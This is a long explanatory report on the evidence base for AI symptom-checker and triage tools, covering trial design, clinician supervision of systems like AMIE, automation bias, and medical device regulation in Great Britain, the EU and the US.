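A staged launch collects evidence from patients who act on the advice, but it usually begins with those least likely to be in danger. If only one in 1,000 young adults with a sore throat has an emergency, the team needs about 300,000 interviews to see 300 emergencies. A first stage with no misses may therefore show little more than that few of the patients had emergencies.

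A large number of patients makes up for some of this. Suppose each of the first 200,000 patients of My NHS GP makes one clinical request in a year and 1% of the requests are emergencies. That would be 2,000 emergencies. If the tool missed 5% of them, NHS England could estimate that rate to within about one percentage point by tracing what happened to every patient. If somebody collects the data, the London launch could produce better evidence on missed emergencies than any published study of symptom checkers.

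### How much worse is still "no worse"?

No study can prove that software is exactly as safe as the staff it replaces, because a difference too small to detect is always possible. Researchers therefore set a non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in safety they will accept. The software passes if the results rule out a larger drop.

*An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* describes such a trial for a faster way to rule out heart attacks in Asian emergency departments. The researchers expected 3% of the patients sent home under usual care to die or have a major cardiac event within 30 days. They set the margin at 1.5 percentage points, citing clinical judgement and earlier studies, and calculated that they needed 4,260 patients. The new method could pass only if the trial ruled out a rate of 4.5% or more, which is 1.5 times the expected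 rate under usual care.

For triage the numbers grow quickly, because only emergencies count. Suppose that staff and software both miss 5% of emergencies, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of showing that the software is no worse. These are approximate figures for a trial that randomises individual patients, and a trial that randomises practices would need more:

| Margin | Emergencies in each group | Interviews in total | Extra misses a year that the margin allows |
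|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 650 | 130,000 | up to 300 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | 294,000 | up to 200 |
| 1 point | 5,900 | 1.2 million | up to 100 |

The last column applies to the imaginary service, which receives 10,000 emergencies a year. Halving the margin makes the trial about four times as large, so whoever pays for it has a reason to prefer a wide margin.

### Forty practices in England

One randomised study of AI triage in English general practice should already have finished collecting data. The University of Manchester's *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (2024) describes a plan to give the AI feature of Patchs to 20 practices and compare them for a year with 20 that use Patchs without it. The AI labels each request routine, urgent or emergency. It moves urgent requests to the top of the practice's inbox and tells patients with an apparent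 emergency to contact the emergency services.

The researchers randomised the practices before contacting any of them, then contacted only those assigned to receive the AI. They feared that practices in the control group would be disappointed and stop using Patchs.

The study's main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that take too long to resolve, meaning more than 48 hours for an urgent request and more than 24 for an emergency. In earlier data from 80 practices, staff considered 6.5% of requests urgent or an emergency, and about a quarter of those took too long. The study is designed to detect a fall in that share from 25% to 20%. With 2,928 urgent and emergency requests, it would have a 90% chance of doing so if practices did not differ from one another.

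Practices do differ, and the researchers simulated how much this matters in a study of 40 practices. With no variation between practices, the study was almost certain to detect the fall. As the assumed variation increased, the chance of detecting it dropped to 72%, then 53%, and finally 21%. At about 50 such requests a month per practice, 40 practices would supply some 24,000 in a year, eight times the basic requirement, and the study could still be more likely than not to fail to detect a real improvement.

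The study can't show whether AI triage misses fewer emergencies. Its main outcome includes a request only if staff marked it as urgent or an emergency, or left such a label from the AI unchanged. If Alex wrote about his cough and both the AI and the receptionist considered it routine, his clot would not appear in the results however long he waited. The researchers will also measure the AI's accuracy, but they will treat a "routine" label as correct whenever staff leave it unchanged. They plan to count A&E visits and emergency admissions for each practice as a whole, so a handful of missed emergencies would not be noticeable among thousands of other visits.

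Two other choices could make the AI look better than it is. The main analysis assumes that patients who cancel a request after an automated message have found care elsewhere without delay. It also counts practices that decline the AI as controls, which partly undoes the randomisation. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis without the cancelled requests, and with the declining practices in the group they were randomised to.

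The chief investigator, Benjamin Brown, works part-time for the company that makes Patchs and owns shares in it. To limit his influence, the protocol provides for an independent steering committee and keeps the analysts from knowing which practices had the AI. The study was due to end on 30 April 2026, and its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *AI triage in general practice* (2024), lists no results.

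### Who should choose the number

According to ISRCTN, the Manchester team set its five-point target after consulting seven patients and ten members of practice staff, who picked both the outcome and the size of improvement that would matter. That is a small group, but many studies rely on the researchers' judgement alone to set such figures.

Doctors' own standards are one starting point. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch GPs, found that they generally wanted to keep missed cases of acute coronary syndrome between 0.1% and 1%, and most emergency physicians consider a miss rate below 1% acceptable. Actual rates in general practice are higher. Earlier studies found rates of 0.7% to 2% during surgery hours, and 8.2% in one group of 298 patients that included evening and weekend care. A regulator that held software to the doctors' target might therefore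 reject a tool that does better than the doctors, while using their actual miss rate as the standard would mean accepting more misses than doctors themselves consider acceptable.

Statistics can't settle how wide the margin should be, because setting it means deciding how many extra missed emergencies are acceptable in return for shorter queues or easier access. Companies shouldn't set it for their own products, since they gain from a wide one. The NHS has an interest too, because it pays for every needless trip to A&E and hopes to save on staff. The fairest arrangement would be for an independent public body to set the margin before a study begins, after asking patients a concrete question. Few people can say what they think of a two-point margin, so the body could ask whether they would accept up to 200 more missed emergencies a year if thousands of others could get help without waiting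 on the phone.

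## Whether supervision by clinicians makes up for weak evidence

A company that can't collect hundreds of emergency cases before launch may promise instead that clinicians will supervise its software. The value of that supervision depends on what the clinicians see and when. A doctor might watch each interview as it happens, approve each routing before the patient receives it, read only the cases that the software flags, or audit a sample weeks later.

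The table applies these arrangements to the imaginary service, which conducts a million interviews a year and, at a sensitivity of 95%, misses 500 of its 10,000 emergencies. The hours are rough estimates that assume 15 minutes to watch an interview and speak to the patient afterwards, two minutes to approve a routing, and five minutes to review a flagged or audited case. The software flags 10% of cases, and the auditors read 1%.

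| Arrangement | Misses it can catch in time | Misses it leaves | Clinician hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Wrong urgency, and missing questions if the clinician notices and asks them | Danger signs that neither the software nor the clinician asks about | 250,000 |
| Approving every routing | Wrong urgency, if the danger sign is in the summary | Danger signs that the interview never drew out | 33,000 |
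| Reviewing flagged cases | Mistakes in cases the software found uncertain or contradictory | Every mistake it made confidently | 8,300 |
| Auditing afterwards | Usually none, though a pattern of errors can lead to a fix that protects later patients | Nearly all | 830 |

Watching the interviews live would take more than 150 full-time clinicians, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. They could conduct the interviews themselves in about the same time, so live watching makes sense for a trial but not for a service meant to save clinicians' time.

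### A hundred interviews with a doctor watching

Google has tested live supervision of AMIE, its LLM-based system for medical interviews. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 adults by text up to five days before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. One of seven physicians watched each chat over a video call. The physician had to step in if anyone was at risk of harm, the chat upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

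No physician had to stop a chat, but some intervened. Brodeur and colleagues (*The Lancet*, October 2026) list three remarks to patients. One corrected the date of an operation, one clarified when to seek emergency care, and one checked symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. As the check for an emergency shows, the main advantage of watching live is that the doctor can still ask the patient a question.

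Sivanathan and colleagues criticise this clinic study for leaving out emergencies, an omission that means it provides almost no evidence about under-triage. The researchers also excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. By the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a stop rate of up to 3%, but without emergencies they give no upper limit for the rate of missed emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's handling of real emergencies "remains unstudied".

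The screening let through two patients it was meant to exclude. The clinic had recorded a different complaint when they booked, but during the chat they turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy or mental health. My NHS GP, which the government has described as restricted to non-urgent problems, is likely to let through some patients with urgent ones in the same way.

Supervision also affected who took part and how they behaved. Participants had to share a screen, so they could not use phones, and about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. They also knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Patients at home might do so freely.

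The clinicians who later saw these patients were supposed to read the transcript or summary beforehand, as a further check. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had the chance. Research staff had to email the transcripts, so a link to the clinic's record system would probably help. But a safety case that lists "a clinician reads the summary" as a control should report how often clinicians actually read it.

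Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* quotes the researchers as writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the RCGP, said the study could not show how safe the approach would be without the close supervision it used.

### Following the software, or ignoring it

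Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. It can lead a clinician to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the software did not raise it. Overlooking a problem is the bigger worry in triage, because an under-triaged case reaches the clinician already labelled as less urgent. Such cases are also rare. In the imaginary service, a clinician who approved 200 of the less urgent dispositions a day would see a missed emergency about once every nine working days, and the software would be right about nearly all the others.

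The closest measurements come from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where the software advised clinicians and did not triage patients. Clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma, saw the patient, wrote their notes and could then press a button for advice from GPT-4o. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians had adopted the harmful advice in 67 of those 115 visits (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

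Good advice had less effect. The physicians found safety concerns in the clinicians' original notes for 547 visits, and the software's advice helped remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%).

These figures may reflect clinicians keeping to their original plans rather than preferring bad advice to good. Clinicians made no changes in response to the software in 62% of visits. When the researchers audited the harmful recommendations rated as major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who stuck to the original plan could therefore count as adopting harmful advice at one visit and ignoring helpful advice at another. Teaching clinicians to distrust the software would do little to prevent this. The review still shows that a clinician who has examined the patient can't be relied on to correct the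 software's mistakes.

The same team then ran a randomised trial of a version that gave its advice automatically, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Experts reviewed 1,000 "red alerts", in which the software warned that something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. They rated the advice as safe in 918 cases, but judged that the clinician's decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 716. Only 82 pieces of advice were rated neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned safe advice, and the most common mistake was probably to rely on the software too little.

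A clinician who trusts the software too little could miss an emergency by downgrading a patient it had correctly sent to A&E. A team that relies on clinicians' approval should therefore count the emergencies that clinicians downgrade as well as the ones they catch after the software has missed them.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a clinician has to approve the routing of the woman whose headache began as she lifted a suitcase. The summary might read: "Headache since yesterday. No fever. No head injury. Probable tension headache." Every fact in it is correct, but the software never asked how quickly the pain began, and a busy reader may take the omission to mean that nothing was wrong. The clinician is checking the software's decision against a history that the software collected, so anything the interview missed is also missing from the check. The doctors in the Swiss symptom-checker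 study had the same problem when they judged the software's advice from its own summaries.

A longer interview doesn't necessarily solve this. AMIE's questions depend on its working diagnoses and the information still missing. Brodeur and colleagues found that in successful conversations, the working diagnoses were already more accurate after the first exchange and improved with further questions, while in unsuccessful ones they did not improve. They also concluded that showing doctors the model's reasoning would be unlikely to improve the doctors' diagnoses.

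Summaries written by software can still be useful. Doctors in the Boston study said that AMIE's often contained more detail than the usual intake notes, and compared them to the work of a third-year medical student. They said their appointments shifted from gathering information to verifying it. Doctors can verify a summary when the patient is in the room and they can ask about the headache again, but a clinician approving 200 routings from a screen can't do that. Some of the physicians who watched the chats warned that clinicians could rely on AMIE too much or settle on its diagnosis too early.

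A better summary would include the patient's own words and mark each red flag as reported, denied or not asked, using a list that clinicians had written for the patient's main symptoms. The entry "sudden onset: not asked" would give the clinician a reason to call the woman before approving a routine appointment. If one case in five needed a five-minute call, approvals at the imaginary service would take about 50,000 clinician hours a year instead of 33,000.

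### Letting the software choose what a doctor reads

Reviewing only flagged cases takes clinicians much less time than reviewing every case. A US telemedicine study by Saenz and colleagues, which Sivanathan and colleagues describe, gives some idea of how many mistakes a confidence threshold can flag. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters that cleared the threshold and in 87.0% of those that did not. Disagreements were about three and a half times as common in the cases below the threshold, which a doctor would have reviewed under such a scheme. The threshold also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses later judged unrelated to the true diagnosis.

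That is a real benefit, but it leaves about 40 confident diagnoses that differed from the clinician's, and nearly a fifth of the unrelated diagnoses got through. The study does not show how many of these would have led to under-triage. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right level of care, and agreement with a clinician doesn't guarantee it. The study also included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so Alex, with his cough and apparently unrelated swollen calf, might not have qualified.

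Confidence thresholds also don't work for every model, as the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues showed. A service could add flags that don't depend on confidence, such as pregnancy, a second visit for the same symptom or an unanswered red-flag question. Clinicians would also need to read a random sample of unflagged cases, although it would contain few misses. If flags caught 300 of the imaginary service's 500 misses, a 1% sample of the unflagged cases would contain about two of the other 200.

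### When supervision can buy time

Supporters of supervised use can reply that newly qualified doctors don't have to prove a low miss rate before seeing patients. They work under a senior colleague, who limits the harm from mistakes while both learn what the new doctor can do. Software also has to be used with real patients to produce evidence of how it performs with them, and close supervision makes this safer than an unsupervised launch.

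The Kenyan trial supports this argument. It enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned their clinicians to work with or without the software. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the software group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the software to one more. The experts who reviewed the serious adverse events attributed none to the software. A large increase in treatment failures is therefore unlikely when clinicians are in charge. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare severe harms, and that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Every patient in the trial also saw a clinician, but AI-first triage may send patients home without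 seeing one.

Supervision can limit harm in triage only if the clinician can act before the patient does. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. That may be quick enough for a rash but not for a heart attack. A safer rule would let the software immediately send people to A&E or tell them to call 999, but require a clinician's approval before it tells anyone to wait. If no clinician is available, the software should pass the patient to a staffed service such as NHS 111.

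The team also needs to know how many mistakes its reviewers catch. It could plant cases with known errors among the ordinary ones, as airports do when they show security staff images of bags containing fake weapons. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted emergencies whose danger signs appear in the summary. If they caught 60% of all 500 misses too, the imaginary service's sensitivity would rise from 95% to 98%. But if half of the real misses involve a danger sign that never reached the summary, and reviewers catch none of those, sensitivity rises only to 96.5%. The planted cases should therefore include histories with important questions missing.

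Supervised use also produces evidence only if someone records what the software would have done alone. For example, Brodeur and colleagues recorded AMIE's management plans but hid them from patients and their clinicians. Other doctors then rated these plans alongside the clinicians' plans without being told which was which. The ratings showed no significant difference in safety, but the clinicians' plans scored higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness. The researchers also checked patients' records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. A triage team could store the software's disposition before a clinician changes it, then compare both decisions with what happened to the patient.

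The results apply only to the kind of supervision under which they were obtained. Suppose a service performs well while doctors watch every interview, then has them review only flagged cases. In the imaginary example, this change saves about 240,000 clinician hours a year, but it also removes the doctor who could ask a question the software missed. Under staged authorisation, each reduction in supervision would therefore need its own evidence, including a count of the emergencies that the software misjudged and a clinician corrected.

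## What regulators require before launch

Medical device law sorts products mainly by intended purpose, the use that a manufacturer declares. That declaration largely decides whether software counts as a medical device at all. If it does, the declaration also decides the risk class, which determines whether anyone outside the company reads the evidence before patients use the product. The law might therefore treat two triage chatbots launched in England identically, even if one had been tested in a randomised trial and the other only on vignettes.

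### Telling the patient less

In Great Britain, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Devices fall into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. The manufacturer of a Class I device declares that the device meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA, which does not check the evidence first. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that audits the company and examines its technical files, though often only a sample of them.

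The MHRA covers symptom checkers in an appendix to its software guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*. They are in Class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which puts them in Class IIa. Software allows direct diagnosis if it gives a diagnosis by itself, supplies the decisive information for one, or is claimed to perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For a product aimed at the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. But the MHRA considers software unlikely to be a device if it "only signposts the user to suitable care", such as by advising them to see a GP or go to A&E.

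A manufacturer could therefore describe one program, with the same questions and the same model, in three ways:

| Declared purpose | Likely status in Great Britain | Who checks the evidence before launch |
|---|---|---|
| "Directs adults with new symptoms to a suitable service" | Probably not a device | Nobody, under device law |
| "Lists conditions that match the user's symptoms and how likely each match is" | Class I, or IIa if the list amounts to an indicative diagnosis | The manufacturer, or an approved body if IIa |
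| "Identifies the cause of the user's symptoms as a GP would" | Class IIa | An approved body |

The ranking depends on how much the software tells patients about their illness, and little on what happens if the advice is wrong. If Alex has a clot, telling him to wait a week endangers him whether or not the screen also names bronchitis as the likely cause. A company could move its product down the table by removing the diagnosis from the screen, even if the model still works one out.

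The MHRA could reject any of these readings, and its guidance is inconsistent. It lists "triage" among its "indicative words and phrases", next to "differential diagnosis", so a cautious company may register its product as a device anyway. But NHS England describes My NHS GP as a tool that directs people to the most appropriate service, which is close to the MHRA's example of software that is unlikely to be a device. NHS England has not announced the tool's class. The NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 would require a safety case whether or not the tool is a device.

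Language models make it harder to tell whether software is a medical device, because their wording changes from one conversation to the next. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on the problem with regulators, companies, clinicians and patient representatives, as part of a testing programme called the AI Airlock. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not a statement of policy, participants thought that "You have this disease" suggested that a product was a medical device and "You may have this disease" did not. They could not tell from the current rules whether telling someone they are anaemic, rather than that their iron is low, counts as direct diagnosis. They also thought that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should not settle the matter, and that regulators should look at what the product does.

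### Babylon's Class I chatbot

Long before LLMs, the London company Babylon Health offered a chatbot that asked about symptoms, suggested possible causes and recommended what to do next. NHS patients could use it through GP at Hand, the company's online GP service. Babylon had registered the chatbot as a Class I device, so no approved body had to examine it.

In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions modelled on the exam that British doctors take to become GPs, against an average pass mark of 72%. It described the system's diagnostic ability as on a par with that of human doctors. Under the MHRA's guidance, software moves into Class IIa if it is claimed to perform a clinician's diagnostic tasks. But Babylon's app told its users that it provided information and not a diagnosis. The company could impress investors and health services by comparing its system to doctors,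 while keeping the class given to software that only provides information.

David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, spent several years posting examples of mistakes by Babylon's chatbot online. In one, it suggested a panic attack or depression for a woman with sudden chest pain, but a possible heart attack for a man with the same symptoms. Babylon called him a troll and said he had found 20 genuine errors in about 2,400 tests. That is under 1%, but the errors should be compared with the number of emergencies among his tests, which the company did not give. In December 2020 the MHRA told Watkins in a letter that it shared his concerns.

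Babylon collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons. Watkins, a doctor working in his spare time, did much of the public testing that an approved body might otherwise have done or demanded before launch. The episode doesn't show how often the chatbot missed emergencies, because Watkins was looking for failures and Babylon was defending a product.

### The reclassification that keeps receding

*Chapter 10* (2022), the British government's response to a consultation on software, set out a plan to adopt the classification method of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The method classifies software by how serious the patient's situation is and how strongly the software's output determines the care. The government wanted the scrutiny of software to match its risk more closely, and 82% of the 189 responses on the question were in favour. *The current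 position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes an MHRA plan to move such products up from Class I.

In its 2021 consultation, the MHRA also suggested an "airlock" class for software whose risks nobody yet understood. The MHRA would have restricted and monitored such a product as if it were high-risk until its risks became clear. Sixty per cent of 163 responses supported this, while opponents argued that a company should understand and control the risks before selling the product. The government promised to consider the idea further. The L-plates that the Commission proposed in 2026 are similar.

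On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations for most medical devices. They adopt much of the European approach to classification, but software would generally stay in Class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). Alison McAdams, a lawyer, wrote in *MHRA publishes draft regulations for medical device reform* (2026) that the MHRA had not updated the provisions on software devices, presumably because it was waiting for the National Commission.

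The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 contain some new rules for software. The MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists cybersecurity requirements and "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out future updates in advance. If an approved body approved the plan, the manufacturer could make those updates without a full new certification. This would help the maker of a Class IIa triage tool who expects to replace its language model every few months. The maker of a Class I tool has no certificate to renew, so it can already replace the model without an approved body's approval.

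The draft would also ban misleading or unsupported claims about what a device is for and how well it performs, in advertising as well as on the label. The MHRA could order a company to remove such claims. In 2018, this rule would have made it easier to challenge the gap between Babylon's publicity and its declared purpose.

Parliament still has to approve the regulations. McAdams gives December 2026 as the proposed date for adoption and June 2027 for entry into force, with three more years for makers of general devices to comply.

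### What the National Commission wants changed

For triage, the most relevant part of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) concerns Class I. Many companies assign their own AI products to this class, so the authorities have a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I. Some products may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them.

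Under the L-plate scheme, companies would first supply new models to healthcare providers that had shown they were ready to supervise them. The Commission also wants the MHRA to approve planned changes in advance. It wants health equity treated as part of safety, which would make it harder to hide a high miss rate among women or older patients behind a good average.

Monitoring would continue after authorisation for as long as the product was in use. The public would be able to search for a device's safety information, including adverse incidents, much as they can look up reported side effects of medicines in the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles. The Commission proposes financial penalties for companies that break the rules. It also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state who is responsible for each control, so that a GP practice does not discover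 after an incident that the supplier had "transferred" a hazard to it, as iPlato did with several hazards.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) gives first steps for each of the 44 recommendations that the government has accepted. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA will issue draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and publish a full timetable by spring 2027. During 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and which class they belong in. This is the central question for triage, and the MHRA will be consulting on it again six years after the consultation that produced the 2022 plan.

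### Europe starts higher and may come down

In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class of software. Software that provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body, the European equivalent of an approved body, must examine the evidence.

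A literal reading of Rule 11 would put most triage software in Class III, because a missed heart attack can kill. European authorities soften this in their guidance by using the IMDRF's two questions. Triage counts as "driving" a patient's care, which ranks below deciding the diagnosis or treatment. Software that drives care is Class IIb in critical situations and Class IIa in less serious ones. Alex's possible clot is critical and his cough probably isn't, so the class depends partly on which patients the manufacturer says the tool is for.

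According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the broad wording of Rule 11 has often put software in Class IIa or IIb when companies expected a lower class. Under transitional rules, companies that declared a symptom checker Class I before the regulation took effect in 2021 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if they have applied for certification and do not significantly change its design. Replacing a decision tree with an LLM would almost certainly be a significant change.

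A notified body can approve triage software that no one has tested on patients at home. Every device needs a clinical evaluation, but a manufacturer can base it on published research, existing data and performance tests. The regulation requires a clinical investigation, a planned study of the device in people, only for implants and Class III devices, and it exempts some of those. British law is similar. A notified body may well ask the maker of a triage tool for better data, but the law sets no minimum number of emergencies that the data must include.

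The European Commission now thinks that Rule 11 places too much software above Class I. On 16 December 2025 it proposed making Class I the default, and *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, from the device consultancy deGRANDSON, predicts that most medical software would end up there. Al Khayat, a Commission official, described a narrower aim, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. She said the change was meant to match the class to clinical risk and avoid raising it when software has little effect on patients. By that reasoning, a tool meant to recognise emergencies should stay above Class I. But a company might declare that its tool was only for non-urgent problems, and patients with emergencies would still use it.

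### Triage in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use, along with software for ranking emergency calls and dispatching ambulances. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, arrange for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

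A program that sorts patients at an A&E entrance clearly belongs on that list. An app that asks people at home about a cough may not, if the manufacturer presents it as a way to reach a GP. Being on the list also brings less independent scrutiny than "high-risk" suggests, because companies can assess their own compliance for this kind of use.

Triage software is also automatically high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device that needs review by a notified body, which then checks the AI requirements too. Under the proposed change to Rule 11, a triage tool that dropped to Class I would lose its independent review under device law and would no longer be high-risk by this route. It would then be high-risk only if it counted as emergency triage.

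None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. AI covered by the device regulations now has until 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). For listed uses such as emergency triage, the Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date. Device makers will still have to satisfy both laws, although machinery makers obtained relief.

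### America's two exemptions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for advising clinicians is not a device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that otherwise qualifies merely because it offers a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense.

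The exemption requires that the advice go to a health professional, so it does not cover software that advises patients directly, such as a model that warns Alex he may have a clot. The same model might be exempt if it warned a nurse instead and showed her the symptoms on which the warning was based, although the FDA doubts that clinicians can review advice properly when they have to act at once.

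Another FDA policy allows much of this software to launch without the agency's review. Its guidance on mobile medical apps lists products that may be devices but pose a low enough risk, in the FDA's view, that it does not intend to enforce device rules. The list covers most of what a symptom checker does. It includes software that questions users about their symptoms and recommends the most suitable type of healthcare facility, as well as checklists that return possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional.

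The FDA wrote these examples with simple apps in mind. It published the September 2022 version of the policy two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company with an LLM that questions patients freely could argue that it offers the same service in a more conversational form. The FDA could reply that an LLM is too unpredictable to count as a questionnaire. Until it does, the company has little reason to ask for authorisation.

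If the FDA required authorisation, the company could take one of three main routes. With a 510(k), it shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical study. A De Novo request is for a new type of product with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and normally requires clinical trials. A chatbot for general triage would probably need a De Novo request, because there is no obvious earlier product to compare it with. The FDA would then decide what clinical evidence to require.

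No company seems to have announced FDA authorisation for a patient-facing chatbot that triages every kind of complaint. The FDA has authorised many products described as triage software, but they typically examine scans for signs of conditions such as stroke and move urgent ones up a hospital specialist's list. A buyer told that a supplier has "FDA-cleared AI triage" should ask which kind it is.

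American law already allows pre-agreed change plans like those the MHRA proposes. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will test each one and what result would block it, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original application. For a triage service, the plan might allow a new version of the language model only if it missed none of 300 emergencies that the developers had never seen. By the rule of three, passing that test would make a miss rate above 1% implausible for emergencies like those in the test. The test would not show how the new version interviews patients unless it included live conversations.

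Under the MHRA's draft regulations, a company could use an American authorisation to enter the British market from about 2028. For software, a UK approved body would still have to check for differences between the US and the UK that could affect safety, and would review any change plan. Self-declared Class I software could not use this route. A symptom checker that the FDA had chosen not to regulate could not use it either, because it would have no authorisation.

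### General chatbots

A person with chest tightness can ask ChatGPT the same question they would ask a regulated symptom checker. OpenAI does not present ChatGPT Health as a tool for diagnosis or treatment, and all three jurisdictions define a medical device by what its maker intends it to do. If a company never claims a medical purpose, regulators cannot easily treat its product as a medical device just because millions of people use it like one.

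The disclaimer offers limited protection because regulators can also consider advertising, such as OpenAI's promotion of advice on how urgently people need care. But a company may hardly need the disclaimer for triage. Even if the MHRA treated that promotion as the product's declared purpose, its own guidance suggests that software that only directs people to suitable care is probably not a device. The FDA could reach a similar result through its policy on symptom questionnaires. To close the gap for triage, regulators would therefore have to change how they treat both disclaimers and advice on where to seek care.

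At the MHRA's workshop, participants recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice. They also said that a company that restricts its health chatbot to the uses it has tested may lose customers to a general chatbot that answers everything, leaving patients with a product that lacks those safeguards. The participants did not explain how a regulator would enforce a ban. A blanket refusal could also harm someone with a swollen calf and breathlessness whom the chatbot would otherwise have told to go to A&E.

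The technology trade body techUK, by contrast, complained of "over-classification" of AI as a medical device and asked the MHRA to avoid regulating general or low-risk AI by accident. A rule broad enough to cover ChatGPT's advice on chest pain could, if badly drafted, also cover a search engine. Regulators could draw the line by covering any product that questions users about their own symptoms and then recommends how urgently to seek care, whatever its maker calls it.

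### The three systems compared

| | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is patient-facing triage software a device? | Usually if it suggests conditions; probably not if it only directs people to a service | Usually | It can be, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against simple symptom questionnaires |
| Usual class | I, or IIa if it allows direct diagnosis | IIa or IIb | No settled class for general triage chatbots |
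| Who checks the evidence before launch? | The manufacturer for Class I; an approved body for IIa | A notified body | Nobody for tools the FDA leaves alone; otherwise the FDA |
| Does the law always require a study on real patients? | No | No, for IIa and IIb | No; the FDA decides when a product needs authorisation |
| Minimum sensitivity for emergencies | None | None | None |
| Changing the model after launch | The manufacturer decides for Class I; draft law would allow pre-agreed plans for higher classes | The notified body must approve significant changes | Pre-agreed plans available for authorised devices |
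| General chatbots with no declared medical purpose | Outside device law | Outside device law | Outside device law |
| Main change ahead | Consultation on classes in 2027 | Proposal to lower many software classes; AI Act duties for devices from August 2028 | Possible use of US authorisations in Great Britain from about 2028 |

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so a supplier could need a certificate to offer a triage app to patients in Belfast but only its own declaration to offer it in London.

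### Too loose

Experts quoted in HSJ's *Revealed* called the MHRA's draft regulations "a disgrace" and warned that Britain could have the lowest barrier to entry for high-risk AI devices in the developed world. According to a summary of the article by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), software designed to diagnose a condition could face more scrutiny than software designed to treat it, and a company could certify its own chatbot for severe mental illness in the same class as a walking stick.

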